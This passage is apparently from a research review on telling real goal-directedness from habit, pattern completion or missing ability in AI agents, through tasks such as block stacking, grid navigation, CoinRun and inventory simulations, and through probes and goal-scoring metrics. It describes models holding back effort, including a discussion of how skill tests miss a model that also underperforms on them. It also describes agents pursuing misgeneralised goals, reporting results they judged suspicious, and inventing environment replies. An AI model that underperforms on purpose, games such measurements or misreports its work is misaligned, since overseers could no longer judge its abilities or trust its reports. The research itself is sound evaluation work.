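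They also give an example with five options, one of which is best. The best option pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert is imperfect and chooses the best option with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model chooses option 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the choice as an expert's, it calculates

- weight for "3 is best": 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
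- weight for each other option: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The five weights add up to 0.09, so the probability it assigns to option 3 being best rises from 0.20 to 0.33, even though the choice failed. An expert is six times as likely to choose an option if that option is best, but a missing payout is only three times as likely if the option isn't best. Each further failure therefore doubles the odds that option 3 is best.

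The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, meaning something it did to the world without any inside knowledge. Ortega and colleagues write an action of this kind as do(a). If θ is the best option, a the action and o the result, the two calculations are

- own action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- own action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

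The correct version drops the factor for the choice and keeps the one for the result, so the model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

| Failures in a row on option 3 | Belief in option 3, own action as evidence | Belief in option 3, own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

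Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one of the deluded runs, the model chose the same wrong option 19 times and received only five payouts. In another, it also settled on a wrong option, and in the third it happened to find the best one. In all three runs with the remedy, the model ended up mostly choosing the best option.

A tester could misread such a model in either direction. Its repeated losing choices look like a habit. But if the model happens to try the new best option soon after a change and wins once, its belief in that option rises from 0.20 to 0.82, when the payout alone justifies only 0.43. It then keeps choosing that option and appears to have adapted, although most of the rise came from treating its own lucky choice as evidence.

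To test whether a model counts its own choices as evidence that an option is good, the experimenter can make some of the choices at random and tell the model which ones. A model that reasons correctly should draw the same conclusion from a payout regardless of who made the choice. If it favors an option more after choosing it than after having it assigned at random, even though the payouts were the same, it is counting its own choice as evidence.

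In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found a related effect in small language models that call software tools. After a call failed and the error message was in the context, the models became more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. Gumaan then replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83 per cent of the effect.

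Copying text is simpler than drawing a false conclusion about the world, so these results do not show that the models were deluded in Ortega and colleagues' sense. The models were also small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect weakened with size within each family. Testers can still use one of Gumaan's remedies as a control. It replaces the failed call with a short description of what went wrong, and it removed 76 per cent of the effect. If an agent stops repeating itself after this change, its persistence came largely from the wording of the record.

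Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to prevent self-delusion in training. The model acts, and then an expert who knows the situation reveals what they would have done at that point. Recordings of the expert are generally not enough, because they don't show how the expert would have continued after the model takes a different action. The problem disappears if the model can see everything that guided the expert.

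### One habit for each hidden situation

Researchers designed the two-step task to separate planning from habit without making a rat dislike its food. In a common version, a player chooses between two rockets. The red rocket usually flies to planet A and the blue one to planet B, but each sometimes goes to the other planet. The player may find treasure on arrival, and which planet is more likely to have it changes over time.

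The informative trials are those in which a rocket goes to the planet it reaches less often. Suppose the player takes the red rocket, lands on planet B and finds treasure. A learner that strengthens whatever it just did will take the red rocket again, while a planner will switch to the blue rocket because that one usually goes to planet B. Psychologists therefore look at how often a player repeats a choice after each combination of route (usual or unusual) and result (treasure or none).

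In their 2016 work on meta-RL, Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to a trained network with frozen weights. Each first choice led to its usual state 75 per cent of the time, and the two states gave a reward with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The network's choices showed the planner's pattern, although the algorithm that trained its weights does no planning.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown that habits can produce this pattern. Their simplest example follows four fixed rules:

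- after treasure on planet A, take the red rocket
- after treasure on planet B, take the blue rocket
- after nothing on planet A, take the blue rocket
- after nothing on planet B, take the red rocket

A player with these habits switches to the blue rocket after the unusual trip described above, just as a planner would. But it has only learned which choice tends to be rewarded after each kind of trial, and never works out where either rocket is likely to go.

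A more sophisticated version uses Bayes' rule and all the results so far to estimate which planet is currently better, and has a separate habit for each possibility. Akam and colleagues simulated these strategies in a simplified task where the usual route had a probability of 0.8 and the planets paid out with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An ordinary habit learner won on 59.4 per cent of trials and a planner on 64.9 per cent. The more sophisticated habit learner did about as well as the planner, so their scores would not distinguish them.

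Looking at earlier trials distinguishes the player with four fixed rules from a planner, since that player's choices depend only on the last trial. The Bayesian player is harder to distinguish because it and the planner both base their choices on many earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could tell these two apart by fitting a mathematical model of each strategy to the choices. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked similarly to the Bayesian player. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) supports them, finding that the internal activity of such networks acts as an estimate of the hidden situation.

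The same doubt applies to language models. *CogBench* (2024) gave them a two-step task and scored their "model-basedness" by how past results influenced their choices. A high score could come from planning or from habits tied to hidden states of the task, and the models' training data may also have included descriptions of the task.

The best control is to change where the rockets go. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally swaps the usual and unusual routes. Suppose planet A is the better one and the red rocket usually goes there. With Akam and colleagues' probabilities, the red rocket finds treasure 68 per cent of the time before the swap and 32 per cent after it. A player whose habit is "planet A is good, so take the red rocket" will do badly after the swap, while a planner that notices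 the new routes can switch to the blue rocket.

Swapping the routes changes the environment's dynamics but not the goal, so testing adaptation to the swap also controls for stored habits. This control works only if the network has not already practised the swap. A network trained with both sets of routes could store four habits, one for each combination of which planet is better and which routes are in effect. An environment with ten independent yes-or-no features would have 1,024 combinations, and an experimenter could train a network on some and test it on others. Stored habits would not help with the untrained combinations, but working out the consequences of actions still would.

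### Information that a model does not use

A network can also contain accurate information about a new situation but fail to act on it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, then gave language models a list of words tracing a long random walk across it. As the list grew, the models' internal representations of words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until the representations together resembled the grid.

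The researchers next tested whether the models could use this layout. They gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked for the partner of a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open models answered correctly about 40 per cent of the time. For pairs one square apart, choosing a word that had appeared next to the new one in the walk would have scored about 30 per cent. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75 per cent. They could apply the rule and had encoded the layout, but often failed to combine the two.

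Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it appeared as the beginning of their own reply, but struggled to do even this when it appeared in the user's message and they had to start a new reply. One would expect this behaviour from a system that had learned to extend a sequence but could not use what the sequence revealed for another purpose.

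GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason at length before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both date from 2025, so current models may do better. The more lasting lesson is that decoding a changed rule from a model's activations does not by itself show that the rule influences what the model does.

### Imitators that run experiments

A network trained only to imitate can learn to find out how a new system works and use what it learns. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on an expert's recorded actions. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new way. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. A cue then identified one variable, and the expert made the change that would raise that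 variable most.

The records never included a system in which D influenced E, even indirectly. During testing, the researchers let the trained agent act for itself in systems where changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent tried each variable, and when the cue named E, it usually acted on D. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E.

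This is good evidence against a stored response, because no record showed anyone raising E through D. The agent also did much worse without its own experiments. But its ability depended on varied training. The original records covered 1,277 causal structures, and when the researchers reduced the number to 195, the agent did poorly on new ones.

This result doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues' argument that recordings are not enough in general. In the prize-and-frog example, the expert has information that the imitator never sees. Lampinen and colleagues' expert has to discover how the variables are connected, and the imitator sees the same evidence. The expert's choices therefore carry no hidden information that the imitator could mistakenly infer from its own choices.

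Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text, showed a more limited version of the ability. It played a game in which the reward depended on the colour, shape or texture of some objects, without being told which feature mattered. Its prompt contained four example games that covered only two of these features. In a new game, it could experiment to discover that the third feature mattered and then choose the right object, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

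These systems were small and simple, and the experts in the records experimented first and acted afterwards. The agent imitated that method, but it could not copy the answer.

### When prediction requires working out what serves a goal

Pattern completion and goal-directedness may therefore be compatible. Lampinen and colleagues cite Jacob Andreas's argument that a model has to represent writers' goals to predict their text well. Similarly, to predict how an expert would raise E in an unfamiliar system, an imitator in the five-variable task has to determine which change would raise E. If D stops affecting E, the correct prediction changes.

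For cases like this, the reply succeeds. If the network's calculation of what raises E determines its action, the outcome helps explain the action, and the network is goal-directed to that extent, even though training rewarded only accurate imitation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* similarly concedes that once a chatbot can act through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

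But the argument shows only that predicting a goal-seeker *can* require this calculation. In the two-step task, a few habits predict a planner's choices very well. The program described earlier, which always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice, can also predict very well if the person rarely switches. The reply therefore needs a test with situations new enough for habits and copying to fail. Even then, Lepori and colleagues' results suggest that a model may encode the information it needs without using it.

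A good predictor also reproduces people's failures. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in the training data respond to a permissions error by saving the file elsewhere, and 30 per cent give up. A model that samples responses in these proportions will give up in 30 per cent of runs, even though it can produce the command that works. A system with the goal of saving the file would give up only when it found no way to do so or when trying was no longer worthwhile.

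Pattern completion and goal-directedness are easiest to tell apart in situations where people commonly make a mistake or stop too soon. If a model fails in these situations about as often as people do, even though it gives the best action when asked directly, it is probably reproducing what people do. If it regularly does better, simple imitation is a poor explanation. However, developers also train many language models on the consequences of their own outputs, which can remove common human failures. Such a model may do better than people because it works out which action serves the outcome, or because it has learned better habits. Only rule changes that its training did not cover can help distinguish these two possibilities.

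## Telling a missing goal from a missing ability

Failure to adapt is at least as hard to interpret as success. When the file-saving agent keeps writing to the read-only directory, it may have failed to notice the change, diagnose it or find a way round it. It may also have had the ability to solve the problem but not used it. Only an unused ability suggests that the agent isn't trying to save the report, since an agent that is trying hard can still fail in the other ways. In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna described the hidden rule in the same way before and after it changed in 65.6 per cent of sessions, which suggests that the model had not noticed or not understood the change. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found something closer to an unused ability in an older model, Gemma 2 27B. When asked to calculate which of several options to try next, the model got the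 right answer 89 per cent of the time but often failed to act on it. Telling an agent about the change helps to show whether it failed to notice the change or failed to act on it, but not whether it lacked the skill to adapt or had the skill and didn't use it.

### Achieved and attainable results

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is narrower than selecting behaviour because of its outcome, since it concerns only how much of its ability a model applies to a task somebody has set. Their measure is

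score = (achieved return − random return) / (attainable return − random return)

The return is the total reward a model earns in a task. The random return is the average it would earn by choosing actions at random, and the attainable return is the highest average its abilities allow.

Suppose random choice earns 10, the model earns 16, and full use of its abilities would earn 18. The score is (16 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.75. A weaker model that earns 13, the most its abilities allow, scores 1 despite earning less. A score below 0 means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated its abilities.

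### Stacking blocks

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks. It is not given their heights but can measure them any number of times, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. With one reading each, a model would rank a 9 cm block below an 8 cm block about 20 per cent of the time. With four readings each, this falls to about 5 per cent, so extra measurements are worth taking.

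In another task, the model is told the heights of the blocks and must divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it must also build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts distracting text from Wikipedia. The last task is the same as the third, except that the model isn't told the heights.

To estimate the attainable return in the two-block task, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations. In each, they added errors from this record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and recorded their true combined height. For the longer tasks, they also tested how well a model could list possible arrangements, calculate their heights, pick the best one and build it.

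The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, while most of the others fell clearly short on some tasks, especially those that required measurement. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers from those single readings.

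Fewer measurements don't always indicate low effort, because building the tallest tower only requires knowing which blocks are tallest, while estimating a height requires precision. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two once, and it built the best possible tower. The score is better evidence than the number of measurements because it depends on the finished tower.

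Long transcripts could also have made the models worse at measuring. To check this, Everitt and colleagues guided the Gemini models through each separate skill in a single long context. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length does not account for most of the shortfall, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.

The score also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement specified by the researchers, but did no better than other models when they had to both plan and build, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but still not as good as its abilities allowed.

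### If the skill test also takes effort

The score is too high if a model also holds back in the skill tests. Suppose the model in the numerical example could earn 18, but it holds back in the skill tests and its limit is estimated at 16.5. Its score rises from 0.75 to 6/6.5, or 0.92. If it held back as much in the skill tests as in the full task, its estimated limit would be 16 and its score would be 1.

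Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less motivation than long ones. They argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would have scored 1 or context length would have explained the shortfall. But the results show only that the models held back more in the long tasks. They may also have held back somewhat in the short ones, which would make their true scores lower. A tester can reduce this bias by trying several prompts in each skill test and using the best result.

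The opposite error is to mistake weak planning for a failure to pursue the goal, when a model has every skill it needs but cannot see how to combine them. In the researchers' logs, the models nearly always appeared to understand how to approach the tasks, though in three of the four they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

A low score can also come from a competing goal. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Such a model might still have building the tower as a goal, but with less weight than the tester expects.

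### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the block tasks on newer models, and the original results may not carry over to models that reason at length. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models but could not evaluate them systematically, because the models often made up the environment's replies. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) suggests that reasoning makes a large difference. On tasks that required an external tool, it compared how often models recognised the need for the tool without using it with how often they used the tool without recognising the need. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for the reasoning version.

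*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), the nearest recent counterpart to the block tasks, had four models run a simulated import business for 26 weeks. Each week, the model places an order and writes an assessment of what is happening. Problems can arise without notice in demand, suppliers, freight prices, the port, product quality or a canal, and the model sees only symptoms, such as longer waits at the port. Some problems change the effect of an order; for example, goods arrive late when the port is congested.

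The skill score is similar in form to Everitt and colleagues' measure. It is 0 for a simple ordering rule that ignores the symptoms and 1 for a Bayesian program that is given the same symptoms as the model. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude saved $562 and the Bayesian program saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

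| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill score | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

The models named the problems about equally often, usually within a week, so differences in noticing them cannot explain the differences in cost. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port, but it counted goods stuck behind the congestion as usable stock, stopped ordering and ran out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro placed so many orders and paid so many fees in response to a two-week canal closure that the costs continued after the closure ended.

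These responses look more like poor planning than indifference to cost, but the skill score can't show which it is. The score's upper reference point is the performance of a program that also knows the true probabilities of each problem, not the model's own best effort. To find out what the model could have done, an experimenter would have to tell it exactly what was wrong and test whether it could then choose a good order.

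### Testing the skills under the new rules

The same approach could carry Everitt and colleagues' measure over to changed dynamics. The experimenter has to test the skills under the new rules, because skills measured under the old ones may not transfer. A mouse that steers perfectly on ordinary ice may be hopeless on reversed ice. For the read-only directory, three short tests would do, each in a fresh context:

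1. Show the agent the failed command and the error, and ask for the cause.
2. State the cause, and ask the agent to find a directory that accepts files.
3. Name such a directory, and ask the agent to save the report there.

Suppose the agent passes these tests 90, 80 and 100 per cent of the time. If its successes are independent, it should be able to save the report in 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 72 per cent of full runs. If it saves it in 54 per cent, and random commands never succeed, its score is 0.54/0.72 = 0.75. If it succeeded in 95 per cent of runs before the change, the adaptation gap is 41 points. About 23 of them reflect the limits of its skills under the new rules, and the other 18 reflect skills it had but did not use.

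Fixed weights make it easier to tell a missing goal from a missing ability. Once the experimenter clears the context, the agent retains nothing from the skill tests that could reveal the rule change. But the agent may know ways to succeed that the tests don't cover, such as restoring write access to /workspace. The tests would then understate its ability, and its score could exceed 1.

It is harder to classify a failure to notice a fault as a missing goal or a missing ability. In the first test, the agent is asked for a cause, so it learns that there is something to explain. An agent that can diagnose the fault when asked but never looks for one will lose points for unused ability. That is reasonable if an error message is in plain view, but less so if the only clue is subtle. One run of the log-counting task of Singh and colleagues is a clearer case. GPT-5.5 called its counts of zero suspicious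 but reported them anyway. It had noticed the problem, so if it could decode the files when asked, it left a relevant skill unused.

### An agent on a grid

Skill tests do not show what an agent believed when it acted. An agent that thinks the directory is still writable may retry the command because it is trying to produce the report. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, looks for such beliefs by combining behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internal activations.

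The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, running at low reasoning effort. It had to reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text, moving one square at a time with the whole grid in view. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. It also did worse when there were more walls.

The researchers then rotated or reflected the grids, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected success or accuracy in 300 pairs of grids, and the estimated effects were small. The agent evidently did not rely on a preferred direction or a familiar layout.

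However, these changes keep the movement rules the same. "Up" still moves the agent up, and the new map is in full view, so the agent only has to read it. The study therefore does not test adaptation to changed dynamics. An experimenter could test that by swapping the effects of "up" and "down" without telling the agent, as in the ForkWorld experiment.

Arghal and colleagues left partly hidden grids out of their main study because the models performed so poorly on them. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps and headed for known dead ends. The models rarely reasoned about their past moves, which they would also need to do to discover a swapped command.

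Another experiment added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still collected the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs, so the key distracted the agent without replacing its goal.

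Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how to use keys and doors. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Collecting it added no steps, so this result is weaker evidence of a competing goal.

### Reading a map and a plan

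A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the activations from just before the model started reasoning, together with the coordinates of a square, and trained it to predict what the square contained. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler, linear probe.

The resulting map was coarse. It placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions, but often missed walls. Its accuracy fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent afterwards, perhaps because the layout was no longer useful once the model had selected a move.

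A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. When applied after the agent had reasoned, the best version got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. But no probe got all of the first five moves right more than 7.3 per cent of the time. Larger probes did not consistently do better, which suggests that the probes were not simply solving the maze themselves.

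### A wrong belief or a lack of pursuit

Suppose the goal is on the right and the agent goes left. If its internal map shows the goal on the left, the agent may be pursuing the goal with a false belief about where it is. If the map correctly shows the goal on the right, the move needs another explanation.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs explain a substantial share of the failures.

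That conclusion assumes the agent acted on the decoded map, and other figures in the study give reason to doubt this. The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time and on the real grid 86.9 per cent of the time. Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right on the real grid, so the map leaves out some of the information that guided the agent. The moves fit the map better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as correct.

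The same comparison could help interpret the file-saving run. An experimenter could train a probe to detect whether the agent represents /workspace as writable, then compare the probe's output with the agent's next command.

| Decoded belief about /workspace | Next command | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Writable | Tries /workspace again | The agent has a false belief and may still be pursuing the report |
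| Read-only | Tries /workspace again | The agent lacks another method or is not pursuing the report |
| Read-only | Tries another directory | The agent is using the information, as pursuit would require |
| Writable | Tries another directory | The probe has probably missed what guides the agent |

In the second case, the skill tests can show whether the agent has another method.

### Whether decoded information drives behaviour

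The decoded map could also have no effect on the agent's moves, like some of the representations that Lepori and colleagues studied. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once did, but doing this for the part of the input that describes the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. The experiment therefore did not establish that the decoded map affects the agent's moves, and the researchers consider the question open.

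In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Gemma-2-9B as it labelled statements true or false. They divided the model's activations into features and removed some of those that a truth probe used. Removing features that also strongly affected the model's output changed up to 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

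Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found internal signals in image-processing networks that affected the networks' counts of objects, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. An agent that adapts to a hidden change must carry some trace of which rules are in force, as the theorem of Yamin and colleagues requires, but a particular probe may fail to find it.

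Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied GPT-OSS-20B and two other models and found that the models' main failure was in acting on their beliefs. In a repeated game, the researchers used probes to estimate how often an opponent would choose each of two moves. The best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games.

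The probe finding shows that the information was available, but not that the models believed it and failed to act on it. For this particular estimate, a simple predictor that saw only the record of the game did almost as well as the probe. The probe may therefore have been picking up a record of the opponent's moves rather than a conclusion the models had drawn from it.

Sobotka and colleagues also shifted the models' activations in the direction that the probes associated with a different belief about the opponent. In about 70 per cent of trials, this moved the models' choices closer to those they made when that belief was true. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the decoded information had some influence on the choices, but not much.

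An experimenter could do the same to the file-saving agent by pushing its activations in the "read-only" direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, recommends testing whether such a direction is necessary for the behaviour and whether changing it leaves other behaviour unchanged. If the agent then saved the report elsewhere, it probably failed earlier because it wrongly believed it could write to the directory. If it had passed all three skill tests and now described the directory as read-only but kept trying to write there, the better explanation would be that it wasn't pursuing the goal of saving the report.

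## Working out which goal the behaviour serves

One adaptation can serve several goals. Switching directory in the file-saving task, for example, both produces the report and gets a save command to finish without an error. Repeating the test would not distinguish between these goals, since the same command serves both every time.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and lava, and collects a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

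They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same experiment to explain the problem.

The success rate alone could have hidden which goal the agent was pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun*, and it got the coin in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A program that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

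Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by changing a rule of the game so that the agent could pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so a tester who relied on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

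In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

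All these agents learned goals that coincided, or nearly coincided, with the reward in training. Varying the training levels can prevent this. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from an agent's training, using more than 100 training procedures and over 250 new environments for each. A tester who knows how an agent was trained can look for goals that always coincided in training and begin with tests that separate them.

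### Changes that separate two goals

A change can distinguish two goals only if an agent pursuing one would act differently from an agent pursuing the other. Suppose the file-saving agent can use its usual directory or a second one. It may try both on a practice file and open the results, but it can save the real report only once.

| Change | What the computer does | Best choice if the goal is a complete report | Best choice if the goal is a save without an error |
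|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked directory | The usual directory gives an error and saves nothing; the second works normally | Second directory | Second directory |
| False success | The usual directory reports success but saves an empty file; the second saves the report but gives an error | Second directory | Usual directory |
| False error | The usual directory saves the report but gives an error; the second reports success but saves an empty file | Usual directory | Second directory |

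Blocking the directory does not change the odds between the goals, however many runs the tester adds. Under false success, if an agent takes the action that best serves its goal 90 per cent of the time, each use of the second directory multiplies by nine the odds that its goal is the report.

The tester needs both the false success and the false error changes. Under false success, an agent that switches directory whenever anything looks unusual would seem to have the report as its goal. But it would also switch under false error, where switching loses the report.

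### Scoring a candidate goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than random choice does. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. The tester writes the goal as a utility function U and imagines an agent that takes action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

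The number β sets how reliably this imaginary agent chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to choosing perfectly. For any given level of success, it is the most random agent that achieves that level, so it adds as few assumptions as possible to the goal itself. For one decision among n options, the score is

score = max over β of E[ log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

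where the average covers the situations S that the real system meets and the actions D that it takes. With several decisions, the tester adds up the terms.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, so the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random choice it is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

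The same calculation shows why the coin had to move. Suppose a mouse always goes right. If the cheese is also always on the right, "get the cheese" and "go right" both score 0.69. If the cheese is on the left half the time, "go right" still scores 0.69 but "get the cheese" scores 0, because it predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance.

A goal that is easy to satisfy gets a low score even when the agent always achieves it. Suppose an agent can save to four directories, three of which the user can open, and it always picks one of those three, directory A. "Save where the user can open it" scores log(4/3) = 0.29, while "save in A" scores log 4 = 1.39. The narrower goal scores higher because it predicts the choice more exactly. If A then disappears and the agent picks another directory that the user can open, "save in A" scores 0 among the remaining three and the broader goal scores log(3/2)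 = 0.41.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. If the agent's own actions count as outcomes, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing the text it produces would be pointless. If the tester overlooks the real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, that step scores at least as high as the outcome. The score therefore cannot separate a means from an end. Kenton and colleagues do this by cutting causal links. However, the score can compare several candidate goals, unlike Everitt and colleagues' measure of how fully a model uses its abilities.

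Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid having to list candidate goals. They generate some policies by choosing a reward at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, and others completely at random. A policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | optimised for a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

A classifier estimates this ratio. If both kinds of policy are equally common and the classifier gives a 90 per cent probability that a policy was optimised, G is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In small artificial environments, the most useful clue was how often the policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less. A high G is evidence that a policy serves some goal but does not identify the goal, so this method cannot distinguish an agent that is after the coin from one that is after the wall.

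### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

How an agent pursues a goal also depends on what it believes its actions will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. It knows exactly how often each works in ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

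They describe two models of the disease that fit all the data on ordinary patients equally well. Their equations give these success rates:

| Patients | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either model | 60% | 40% |
| Patients on the second drug, if blood pressure favours A | 80% | 20% |
| Patients on the second drug, if blood pressure favours B | 40% | 80% |

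A system whose goal is to help patients might therefore keep choosing A or switch to B, and a tester can't tell which from its earlier behaviour. One who believed blood pressure favours A could mistake a switch to B for evidence of a different goal.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that something has changed but not how, a tester cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any choice. Observing the system in several environments narrows the possibilities. Once the system has learned what its actions do in the new environment, a tester who knows its goal can predict its choices there. This is another reason to let the system see the results of its actions before judging its goal.

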